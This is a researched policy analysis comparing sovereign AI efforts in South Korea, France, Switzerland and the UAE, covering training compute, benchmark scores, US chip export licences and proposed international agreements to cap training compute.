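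That answer makes outright cheating unlikely, but it does not rule out milder tuning, which can inflate open-weight models' scores on public tests. LG and SK Telecom had not bought such data, so Motif's purchase may explain some of its lead over them, and 47 probably makes Motif look closer to the frontier than it is.

Motif lost the contest on the other 60 points. The ministry said that experts and users had found its model less usable than the others, and according to Kan and colleagues it came last with both groups. If each index point was worth a quarter of a contest point, Motif's 16-point lead over LG earned it only 4 points, the gap the ministry reported between the best and worst benchmark totals. The users' scores alone could cancel that lead, because 5 points separated their first choice from their last.

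Kan and colleagues think the decision was a mistake. The users knew which company had made each model, so they may have favoured famous names, and the experts scored things like "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", where a conglomerate has an obvious advantage. In the decision's favour, a trial version of Motif's model had garbled a line of the Korean national anthem and mixed stray English words into it, and a ministry that wants Korean offices to use the winning model has reason to care about such errors. But Upstage advanced even though its trial version had invented a new fourth verse.

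Whoever was right, the verdict on usability has little bearing on how close South Korea's models are to the frontier. The three remaining contestants scored at most 37 on the index, so by eliminating Motif the government dropped the contestant that had come closest to the target. Motif still has some public business, because it had already agreed to supply models to a consortium under the telephone company KT, one of three the government picked in August to run a free public chatbot service.

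### The frontier programme

At the August briefing, the ministry also said it was considering restructuring the project. Its table compared the Korean scores with those of the leading American models, and Money Today reported that officials considered the gap significant. They were already discussing whether to concentrate chips on one effort instead of dividing them among several companies.

Ryu announced the new plan on 2 October. The contest would continue and produce two winners, but with more emphasis on models for particular industries. A separate programme would aim for the frontier with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of government money. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), Ryu told reporters that the competition had entered a different phase in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Bae had written a few days earlier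 that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI "could become far wider than it is today".

Most of the money is for chips. In September, 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reported that the budget proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips, or about $285,000 per chip. By SemiAnalysis' figures, DeepSeek's chips cost about a tenth as much each, including servers, so the Korean sum probably covers much more than hardware. Another 800 billion won is for about 1 trillion tokens of high-quality training data. That is about a hundred times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3, which was trained on nearly 15 times as many tokens.

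The state will invest this money as a shareholder, and companies must add private funds. Bae told parliament that the ministry had first meant to give the programme to the two winners of the contest, but that giving 10,000 chips to a company that had been receiving 1,000 would look like favouritism. The ministry decided instead to open a new competition and take shares in return for the money. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the total at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors, and warned that a company with so much capital could gain a monopoly.

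The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It kept the ministry's AI spending at the 9.4 trillion won the government had proposed, about 85% more than in 2026 (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). That article gives 4.6 trillion won for the frontier model rather than 4.7 trillion, probably because it rounds down the 4.65 trillion total for chips and data. The ministry planned to invite bids as soon as the budget passed and to choose the recipients around February 2027, when the contest's final round is also due to end (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). Work is to begin in March.

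### What the change of plan implies

Ryu rejected the claim that modest budgets are enough, saying the government could not catch up with frontier models by supplying 1,000 chips at a time and would have to invest on a completely different scale. Even then, Ryu said, it would be unrealistic to aim to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. The goal was a model nearly as good as China's best, according to the interview in 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*.

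This goal is hardly higher than the one the contest started with. A model at the level of Kimi K3 in July 2026 would have had 95% of the leading score, which is what the ministry asked for in 2025. The state's budget for reaching it, excluding private money, has grown from about $350 million to about $3.5 billion. The Korean government's own estimate of what it takes to come near the frontier has therefore risen tenfold in a little over a year.

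The estimate is not neutral, because Ryu based it partly on what the competing companies had told the ministry, and they stand to receive the money. The ministry also has reason to blame the budget, since its contest has missed its target. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, wrote that "what was lacking was our strategy," pointing out that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began.

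Even so, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, and all 16 trillion won, about $12 billion, would cover only about three months of that. The Korean state's contribution would cover less than a month. If each Vera Rubin chip does the work of ten H100s, which is a generous assumption, the 10,000 chips would equal 100,000 H100s. That is less than a sixth of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading American developers, had at the end of 2025, but twice what SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had when it released R1. Given those two figures, Ryu's goal of approaching China's best models seems sensible.

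Korean companies may eventually have much more computing power. In July SK Group, GS Group, Naver and others backed a plan to spend $919 billion on data centres, with a capacity of 8.4 gigawatts by 2029. Kan and colleagues think the timetable is achievable but expect the owners to sell much of the capacity to OpenAI or Anthropic. Korea would still depend on Nvidia for chips, because its own AI chip designers are well behind.

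The new programme also faces problems that money would not solve. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the original contest had itself been an attempt to build a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Choi wants the government to say what the new programme should achieve and how long that will take. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the two programmes can coexist, because companies and public bodies will prefer the frontier model if it succeeds.

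Choosing who gets the chips is also difficult. In the contest, teams with similar allotments produced models that scored from 31 to 47, so giving ten times as many chips to the wrong teams could achieve less than the ministry hopes. Many now recommend concentrating the government's resources on one established company. If it had done so in 2025, it would probably have picked LG or SK Telecom, and Motif might never have trained a large model. Ryu has promised start-ups a fair chance in the new competition. But the winners will have to match the state's investment with private money, and Motif has raised only $17 million since it was founded, so it would almost certainly need one of the conglomerates as a partner to take part.

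## France and Switzerland: Mistral and Apertus

Motif built its model with fewer than 30 people and $17 million. Mistral AI, France's best-known developer, has far more of both. In September 2026, three years after its launch, it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, this was the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. The sum is close to what South Korea's government has budgeted for its frontier programme. Samsung led the round, and ASML, the Dutch company which makes advanced chipmaking machines, had led the one before. Nvidia and France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, also took part.

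Switzerland's model, Apertus, came from the public sector. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss supercomputing centre, CSCS. They had more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3, and they published an unusually frank account of what went wrong. Apertus is therefore a good case for studying what a country needs besides chips.

### Mistral's chips and models

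Mistral released a new flagship, Large 3, in December 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Its dimensions are nearly the same as those of DeepSeek-V3, whose design had been public for a year.

Large 4 followed on 6 October 2026. Mistral says it has 1.05 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active, the same as DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Mistral trained it on 3,800 chips of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation in its own European data centres. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, put the training time at roughly two months.

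Running 3,800 chips for two months provides about 5.5 million chip-hours. A Blackwell chip does a little over twice as much arithmetic per hour as an H800, so the run equals about 12 million H800-hours, or four times what DeepSeek reported for V3 and R1 together. If Mistral used its chips about as efficiently as DeepSeek did, the run took around 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At the $6.80 per chip-hour that South Korea's ministry expected to pay, it would have cost about $37 million, roughly 1% of the money Mistral had just raised.

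Mistral plans to spend part of that money on more computing capacity for training, but it did not specify a number of chips in its announcement. The 3,800 chips behind Large 4 are equivalent to about 8,600 H100s, roughly a seventieth of what even SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, because SpaceXAI's figure covers all its computing and Mistral may have other chips. But even if Mistral spent the whole €3 billion on computing, it would match only what Anthropic spent in about a month in the summer of 2026.

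### How Mistral's models scored

The independent evidence on Large 3 is thin. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in the same month as Large 3, had the top score of 51 on the revised index. Design for Online's *Mistral Large 3*, which republishes Artificial Analysis's figures, lists 22.8 for Mistral's model but does not name the index version. If the versions match, Large 3 scored less than half as high as GPT-5.2. The same page lists 68% on doctoral-level science questions, slightly below the 71.5% that DeepSeek had reported for R1 eleven months earlier.

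Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.2 could reason at length before answering, while Large 3 answered directly. But Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Large 3* also rates the model below average among open-weight models of similar size that answer directly.

The evidence for Large 4 is better. Its preview version scored 38 on the index in early October, one point behind DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and ranked 64th of 225 models, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, ranked it as the best model from outside the United States and China, but behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Motif 3's score of 47 in August presumably came from an earlier, easier version of the index, so it cannot be compared with Mistral's 38.

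Three weeks later Artificial Analysis changed the index again, so that about 60% of the tests were private or had secret answers. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automated French news summary, reported that twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points each, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The gap between the best closed model and the best published weights grew from 12 points to 26. If Opus 5.5 was that closed model, the scores were:

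| | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| Best published weights (inferred) | about 46 | about 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 38 | 25 |

Large 4 scored seven or eight points below the best open-weight model, which was almost certainly Chinese, on both the old and new versions of the index. Its distance from the American leader varied much more, with 66% of the top score on the old version and 43% on the new one. This is another reason to distrust public tests as a measure of how close a follower is to the leader.

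Mistral published the weights at the end of October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Mistral says the extra training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 28% to 41%. The model's score on the whole index rose only one point, from 25 to 26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* breaks the 26 down by category, with scores ranging from 40.6 in knowledge work to 13.0 in science.

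Large 4 does better on some narrower tests. Mistral reports that it tied with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on an independent index of coding agents while using 47% fewer tokens. It also scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test in which a model must reproduce a software flaw and then repair it. However, *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) points out that several leading closed models score near zero on that test because they refuse to do it. On the wider cybersecurity index that includes the test, Mistral's own chart shows Large 4 at 51%, behind Xiaomi's model at 56% and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at 57%.

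Mistral's shortage of chips relative to the American companies can explain much of the gap between them, but not why DeepSeek's small model, V4.1-Flash, scored slightly higher than Mistral's Large 4. DeepSeek trained V4 Flash, the predecessor of V4.1-Flash, with about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a sixth of the estimate for Large 4. Even if V4.1-Flash took twice as much computing as its predecessor and the estimate for Large 4 is twice the true figure, Mistral would still have used more computing for a slightly lower score.

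### What Mistral is aiming for

When it released the weights, Mistral said it was committed to "building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly". Large 4 falls far short of that goal. Guillaume Lample, the company's chief scientist, made the more modest claim that the model was "at the frontier of open weight models", which is fair for its coding but not for its overall score on the index.

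Mistral described another goal in its funding announcement, where it argued that the race to build the most powerful model belonged to the first wave of generative AI and that organizations now want to use AI without giving up control of it. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a sales pitch to businesses that fear losing access to closed models. A bank or ministry can run Large 4 on its own servers, where nobody abroad can switch it off.

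Both goals make commercial sense, and the second can pay for the first, but success at the second would not show that France can build frontier AI. By October 2026 Mistral had Europe's largest funding round, its own data centres and a science team that had grown from three people to about 300. With these resources, it had come close to the best Chinese open models.

### Apertus and V3

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe two models, of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both are dense. For the larger one, the rule of thumb gives:

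6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 70 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Operations per token | 222 billion | 420 billion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
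| Chips | 2,048 | up to 4,096 |

The two models trained on almost the same number of tokens, so nearly all the difference in compute comes from the active parameters.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues call Apertus the leading fully open model, meaning that its developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. They report that it rivals or beats open-weight models of similar size on multilingual tests, but they do not claim that it matches V3. Sanderson and colleagues judged V3 at least as good as Llama 3.1 405B, a model nearly six times as large as Apertus. V3 was therefore very probably better than Apertus at mathematics, programming and most work in English, though this indirect comparison cannot show by how much.

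Apertus also came out nine months after V3, so the Swiss had access to DeepSeek's published methods. They used nearly twice V3's training compute and still probably got a weaker model. A lack of chips therefore did not hold them back at this scale.

### Why Apertus got less from more compute

The technical report gives most support to the choice of architecture as an explanation. The team investigated mixture of experts but had not tested it enough to risk using it when training began. Sanderson and colleagues credit that design with a 7- to 11-fold gain in efficiency, which could by itself outweigh Apertus' advantage in compute several times over.

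The team did make other improvements, adopting a new optimizer and a new activation function, the formula that determines how strongly each unit in the network responds to its input. With these and several smaller changes, a 3-billion-parameter model reached the same training loss with 30% to 40% fewer tokens. In a second trial, the researchers used their recipe to repeat the start of training for OLMo 2, a fully open American model. They needed 46% fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters but only 30% fewer at 7 billion. If the saving kept shrinking as models grew, it was below 30% at 70 billion.

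The report also supports a second explanation, that the team lacked time to prepare the final run. Late in training, the team switched to 8-bit arithmetic, the technique DeepSeek had used for V3. Training sped up by about 26%, but after roughly 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply, and the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and to 16-bit arithmetic.

Before V3, DeepSeek ran an 8-bit trial for about a trillion tokens, using roughly 4% of V3's pre-training compute. The largest architecture trials that Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe used about 0.05% of Apertus' compute and at most 100 billion tokens. A trial that short would have ended before the trouble appeared.

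They also suspect that they set the larger model's learning rate too low. The learning rate determines how far each training step changes the parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter model's peak rate was about a tenth of the smaller model's. Developers usually lower the rate and switch to their best data near the end of training, which improves the model markedly. The smaller Apertus improved at this stage, but the larger one hardly did. The researchers are not sure why, and write that their tight schedule kept them from testing more learning rates at scale.

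The run was otherwise very stable. Training of the larger model failed only once, which the team attributed to hardware, and the researchers were able to extend it from a planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. They clearly knew how to keep thousands of chips working together, but were less sure which settings and shortcuts would work at full size.

The effect of the data is harder to judge. Apertus' developers left out websites that had used a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Most developers who respect these files check them only when they collect a page, but the Swiss team also applied the sites' preferences as of January 2025 to pages from earlier years. It used only code with permissive licences and removed personal information and toxic text.

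The team trained on as many tokens as DeepSeek, so these rules did not leave it short of text. They could have lowered the quality of that text if publishers of carefully edited writing were more likely to opt out. Patel and Han's small models gained so much from better data that even a modest loss of quality might matter. The technical report describes Apertus's filters but does not establish how much they hurt its performance.

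To stop the model from memorizing texts, the team also used a method called Goldfish loss, which leaves 2% of the tokens out of the training objective. The 50 tokens before each token determine whether it is left out, so a repeated passage has the same gaps each time and the model never learns to recite it in full. The method prevented word-for-word recall even of passages the model had seen 128 times. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that it had little effect on performance.

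Post-training probably explains a good part of the difference in mathematics and programming. The Swiss team trained Apertus on example answers and then on preferences between answers. It did not add a long stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as DeepSeek had for R1. Such training had made R1-Zero far better at mathematics, and three weeks of reinforcement learning improved Mistral's model considerably at command-line work. V3 also benefited from learning from an early R1-series model. It is unknown how much Apertus would have gained from the same training, because a weaker base model may gain less.

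The lack of distillation is a weaker explanation. The team excluded post-training data with restrictive licences, which would rule out answers from many commercial models. That probably weakened Apertus, since smaller models have improved a great deal by training on R1's answers. But the report does not measure the loss, and V3's developers deny deliberately using other companies' models.

Finally, the Swiss set out to build a model for many languages. About 40% of Apertus's training data was in languages other than English, and the data covered 1,811 languages in all. Post-training covered 149, and the team tested the model on many African languages that, as far as they knew, no open model's developers had considered before. They also prepared data specifically for Romansh, which few people outside eastern Switzerland speak. DeepSeek concentrated on English and Chinese, so Apertus may well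 be better in hundreds of other languages.

This does little to raise a model's place in general rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index of nine tests, mainly in English, and lists a multilingual test among the extras that do not count towards the score. Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages and also gains little from this in the ranking. The choice of languages therefore explains part of Apertus' apparent weakness, but it does not explain the failed attempt at 8-bit training or the doubtful learning rate.

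### Skill and data as separate requirements

Switzerland had the chips for a model like V3 but lacked tested methods for using them as well as DeepSeek did. Anyone could read in 2025 that DeepSeek had combined mixture of experts with 8-bit training, but a team still had to make both work in its own software, with its own data, and find out which results from its small experiments would not hold at full scale. DeepSeek had built and trained V2 before V3, whereas the Swiss planned their design and their largest run on one tight schedule.

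Skill depends partly on compute, because a team acquires it partly through experiments and failed runs, which need chips. It also takes time to develop, and hiring more people does not always speed this up. Even Motif needed thirteen months to get from its first small model to Motif 3. Mistral had about ten times as many scientists as Motif had employees and had already built several generations of models, but its flagship still scored no higher than a small DeepSeek model.

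Data differs from both because the obstacle can be a law or a deliberate choice. Hernández-Cano and colleagues designed their filters to satisfy the data provisions of the EU's AI Act. A government that wants its national model to respect opt-outs and serve many languages may have to accept lower scores in English, even if it buys more chips. It could pay to license text instead, as South Korea is doing, but little text exists in small languages.

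Some of the Swiss team's problems are easier to solve than a shortage of chips. The team lists mixture of experts and 8-bit training for future versions, and teams in other countries can use its published code and checkpoints and learn from its published mistakes. Better methods might bring a second Apertus to V3's level or beyond on similar hardware, but they would not bring it to the frontier of 2026, because Grok 4 took about 80 times as much compute as Apertus.

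## The United Arab Emirates: capital and energy with imported chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) can afford far more chips than Mistral or the Swiss universities have used. G42, a state-backed AI company, has just finished two data-centre buildings near Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts their cost, once equipped, at $7.6 billion, about twice what South Korea's government has budgeted for its frontier programme. The UAE also has cheap energy, but it makes no advanced chips, and the American government decides who in the country may buy them.

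### Falcon 180B

The UAE came close to the frontier before DeepSeek did. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, a dense open-weight model with 180 billion parameters. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips on Amazon's cloud. Its developers judged it one of the three best language models in the world, along with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large. Other developers' open-weight models of the time, such as Meta's Llama 2, were weaker.

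The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 × (180 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

That is slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 about a year later.

| | Falcon 180B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 180 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 3.5 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Operations per token | 1,080 billion | 222 billion |
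| Training compute | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |

V3 was a far better model than Falcon. It was at least as good as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained with about ten times as much compute as Falcon. Falcon's developers claimed only to have improved on Llama 2, so they would probably have needed at least as much compute as Meta to match Llama 3.1 405B with their 2023 methods. If so, training became roughly ten times as efficient in little more than a year. This may exaggerate the field's overall progress, because Falcon's developers may not have been using the best methods of 2023.

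A state that could afford Falcon could therefore have afforded a much better model by the end of 2024, but so could others. The institute turned to much smaller models rather than trying to keep pace at that size. These included Falcon 3, with at most 10 billion parameters, and Falcon-H1, with at most 34 billion.

### K2 Think

In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and Hao, 2025) claimed that the model matched or beat much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, and that it had the best mathematics scores of any open-source model.

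The university started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 instead of training its own base model. It post-trained Qwen2.5 on long worked solutions and added methods that improve answers while the model is running, such as generating several and choosing the best. These methods make the comparison with other models harder to interpret, because a model that gets only one attempt at each problem is at a disadvantage.

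Researchers at ETH Zurich soon raised that objection and found that some of the test problems were in K2 Think's training data. In their own tests, K2 Think did not match the larger models. Even if the original claims had held up, they would have been evidence that the UAE was skilled at post-training, not that it could build such a model from scratch. South Korea's ministry disqualified Naver for borrowing much less from Alibaba than K2 Think did.

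MBZUAI has since trained a base model of its own, K2-V2, and built the second version of K2 Think on it. K2-V2 has 70 billion parameters, as many as the larger Apertus model. But the UAE has not regained the position that Falcon's developers claimed in 2023. On the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, every Emirati model ranked below South Korea's Motif 3, which put them all at least 16 points behind the leader.

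### The Stargate campus

The UAE's plans for computing power are much larger than anything its own developers have used. In May 2025 the Emirati and American presidents unveiled an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). At full capacity it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

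| Stage | Power | Computing power, in H100s | Cost | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 megawatts | 253,000 | $7.6 billion | Built, not yet in service |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | 2,021,000 | $37.9 billion | Projected for early 2028 |
| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts | no estimate | no estimate | Planned |

The figures for computing power and cost are Epoch AI's projections. If they are right, the first two buildings will have about five times the computing power that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek in January 2025. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, the buildings could in theory repeat the final training of V3 and R1 in about 12 hours, and train a model the size of Grok 4 in about ten weeks. The full gigawatt would provide more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

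None of this was operating by late 2026. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI had promised 200 megawatts that year, but on 18 November Epoch AI still listed the site's capacity as zero. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, announced in December that the two buildings were complete (Nagraj, 2026, in *UAE–US AI Campus*). Telecompaper reported in *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* that they were entering commissioning, the testing before normal operation.

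The date for the full gigawatt is even less certain, because Epoch AI based it on satellite images from November 2025, before the war between the United States and Iran. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data-centre facilities in the region. A month later, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that planners now want a network of smaller sites, some underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule. Meanwhile, Khazna is preparing the next phase at the original campus.

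### The American licences

Despite its money, the UAE could not get chips quickly. The United States had restricted sales because of the country's close ties to China (Gulf Today, 2025). G42 had reportedly already agreed to give up its dealings with China in return for American technology. The May 2025 partnership then allowed for up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. Epoch AI interprets the reported agreements as allowing G42, Oracle or both to acquire 100,000 of them.

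The first licences took another six months. American officials withheld them until the UAE settled its promised investments in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. In November 2025 they cleared G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or the equivalent, The Next Web reported. If the first two buildings hold 100,000 chips, as early reports expected, that would fill about a third of them. In January 2026 G42 said it expected its first deliveries within months (ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026)). A licence only sets a maximum, so it does not show how many chips have arrived.

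On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department eased the terms. It moved the UAE into a group of countries that consists mostly of NATO members and other allies and enjoys easier access to American military and industrial goods. For AI chips it kept the licence requirement but exempted certain recipients, which Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists:

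| Recipient in the UAE | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence needed, with no expiry date |
| MGX, a state investment fund | Licence needed, but the department intends to review applications favourably |
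| Other companies | Licence needed, unless the department adds them to the list |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so G42 cannot use it to buy chips for an unlisted company. The department also excluded state-owned corporations and organizations that merely receive government grants. It did not list MBZUAI or the Technology Innovation Institute by name, so they would have to qualify as government agencies to import chips without a licence. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that even approved recipients remain subject to other American restrictions on particular uses and users.

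G42, the UAE's leading AI company, may give up Emirati ownership to secure its chips. To keep its exemption, it must become an American company by April 2027 or apply for approval again. MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Considers US Ownership Structure to Secure Advanced AI Chip Access* cites a Bloomberg report that G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American investors and is also considering a new American entity.

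In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Commerce Department cited the UAE's support in the war on Iran and its commitment to preventing the diversion of American technology as reasons for easing the controls. It added that the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic investment with investment in American AI infrastructure.

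Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that chips might still reach China. She also said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new rule would end the administration's internal debate over licences for companies like G42, some of which had been contentious because the buyers might serve Chinese customers.

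### Hosting chips and controlling them

A state hosts frontier computing power if the chips are on its territory. To control that power, it must also be able to decide who uses the chips and for what, and to replace them as they age. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) likewise distinguishes between location, ownership, operation and legal jurisdiction.

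G42 will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE, but OpenAI will use them, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the site. G42 has said it will deploy its licensed chips under a compliance system approved under Commerce Department guidelines. OpenAI presents the project as part of a programme to help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government", which is a limited kind of sovereignty. Chatham House similarly argues that data centres built with foreign parts or by foreign firms bring only partial gains in sovereignty, and that even the UAE depends on the United States, Nvidia and OpenAI.

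The UAE does have some influence, because its laws apply at the site and it supplies the land and electricity. Brookings warns that a host government could compel companies to hand over data or change how they operate, and that it would gain leverage in disputes if American developers came to depend on its data centres. Gulf investors have also bought stakes in AI infrastructure at a time when several leading developers need capital.

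In an extreme case, the UAE could seize the chips. The first two buildings alone would give it enough, in principle, to train a model the size of Grok 4. But the UAE's Falcon 180B took less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute, and no Emirati team is known to have managed a run on the larger scale. The United States could also stop further deliveries, and the leaders add chips so quickly that a fixed stock would soon be small by comparison. The UAE might therefore match an older frontier once, but it would be unable to keep pace afterward.

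China is the obvious alternative supplier, and Huawei has tried to sell its AI chips to the UAE. DeepSeek reportedly had trouble with Huawei's chips in 2025, which suggests they are still a doubtful substitute for training frontier models. If the chips improve and China has enough to export, the United States alone will no longer be able to limit the UAE.

Until then, a limit on frontier training in the UAE would depend more on Washington's consent than on Abu Dhabi's. The Commerce Department can let G42's exemption lapse, refuse licences to companies that are not on the list, or offer chips as an incentive. It may be able to do the same elsewhere without new regulations. American rules already require a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country, but the department currently enforces this only for certain destinations and for companies based in a smaller group of countries.

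It is unclear whether the United States would use these powers to limit training. It has used access to chips to obtain investment from the UAE and to draw the country away from China, and has loosened the rules for an ally that helped it in a war. A strict limit would put some of those gains at risk and reduce Nvidia's sales, and could leave OpenAI unable to use a data centre it helped to plan.

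## Draft agreements that cap training compute, tested against DeepSeek

The United States can limit AI training in the UAE because the UAE has to import its chips. Several proposed international agreements would use the same dependence to limit training everywhere, either by deciding which states may buy chips or by capping the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. These proposals assume that dangerous models take a lot of computing power to train. V3 is a hard test of that assumption because DeepSeek trained it on only about 2,000 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules.

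### Why the proposals rest on chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with the nuclear industry. Many steps in AI chip production have one to three manufacturers, while each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59. The best AI chips are only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them would not affect ordinary electronics.

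Inspectors can count chips and calculate in advance how many operations a training run will take. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking individual chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because better distributed training methods could let many small sites train a model together.

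### Belfield's nonproliferation agreement for chips

Three months before DeepSeek released V3, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposed a Secure Chips Agreement based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material only to states that comply with international safeguards. A new International AI Agency would set safety rules for frontier AI and check whether states enforced them. Only states that passed could buy the best chips in large numbers.

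The agreement would grow out of the American export controls of October 2022. Its members would begin by giving each advanced chip an identity number and recording every transfer in a registry. Reports from just six companies might be enough at the start. Later, members would audit suppliers and require security features on the chips, such as a way to verify their location. They would refuse chips to states outside the agency only in the last phase.

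Belfield would have national regulators examine training runs above a compute threshold rather than cap them. The threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the time, would rise with the frontier so that it affected only a few developers. The threat of losing access to chips would work because new generations replace old ones so quickly that a state relying on a stockpile would soon fall behind.

These proposals depend on frontier training becoming more expensive. Belfield notes that GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, and that another jump of that size by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and hundreds of billions of dollars. He concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train across scattered sites. He also warns that controls would encourage people to look for methods that need less compute.

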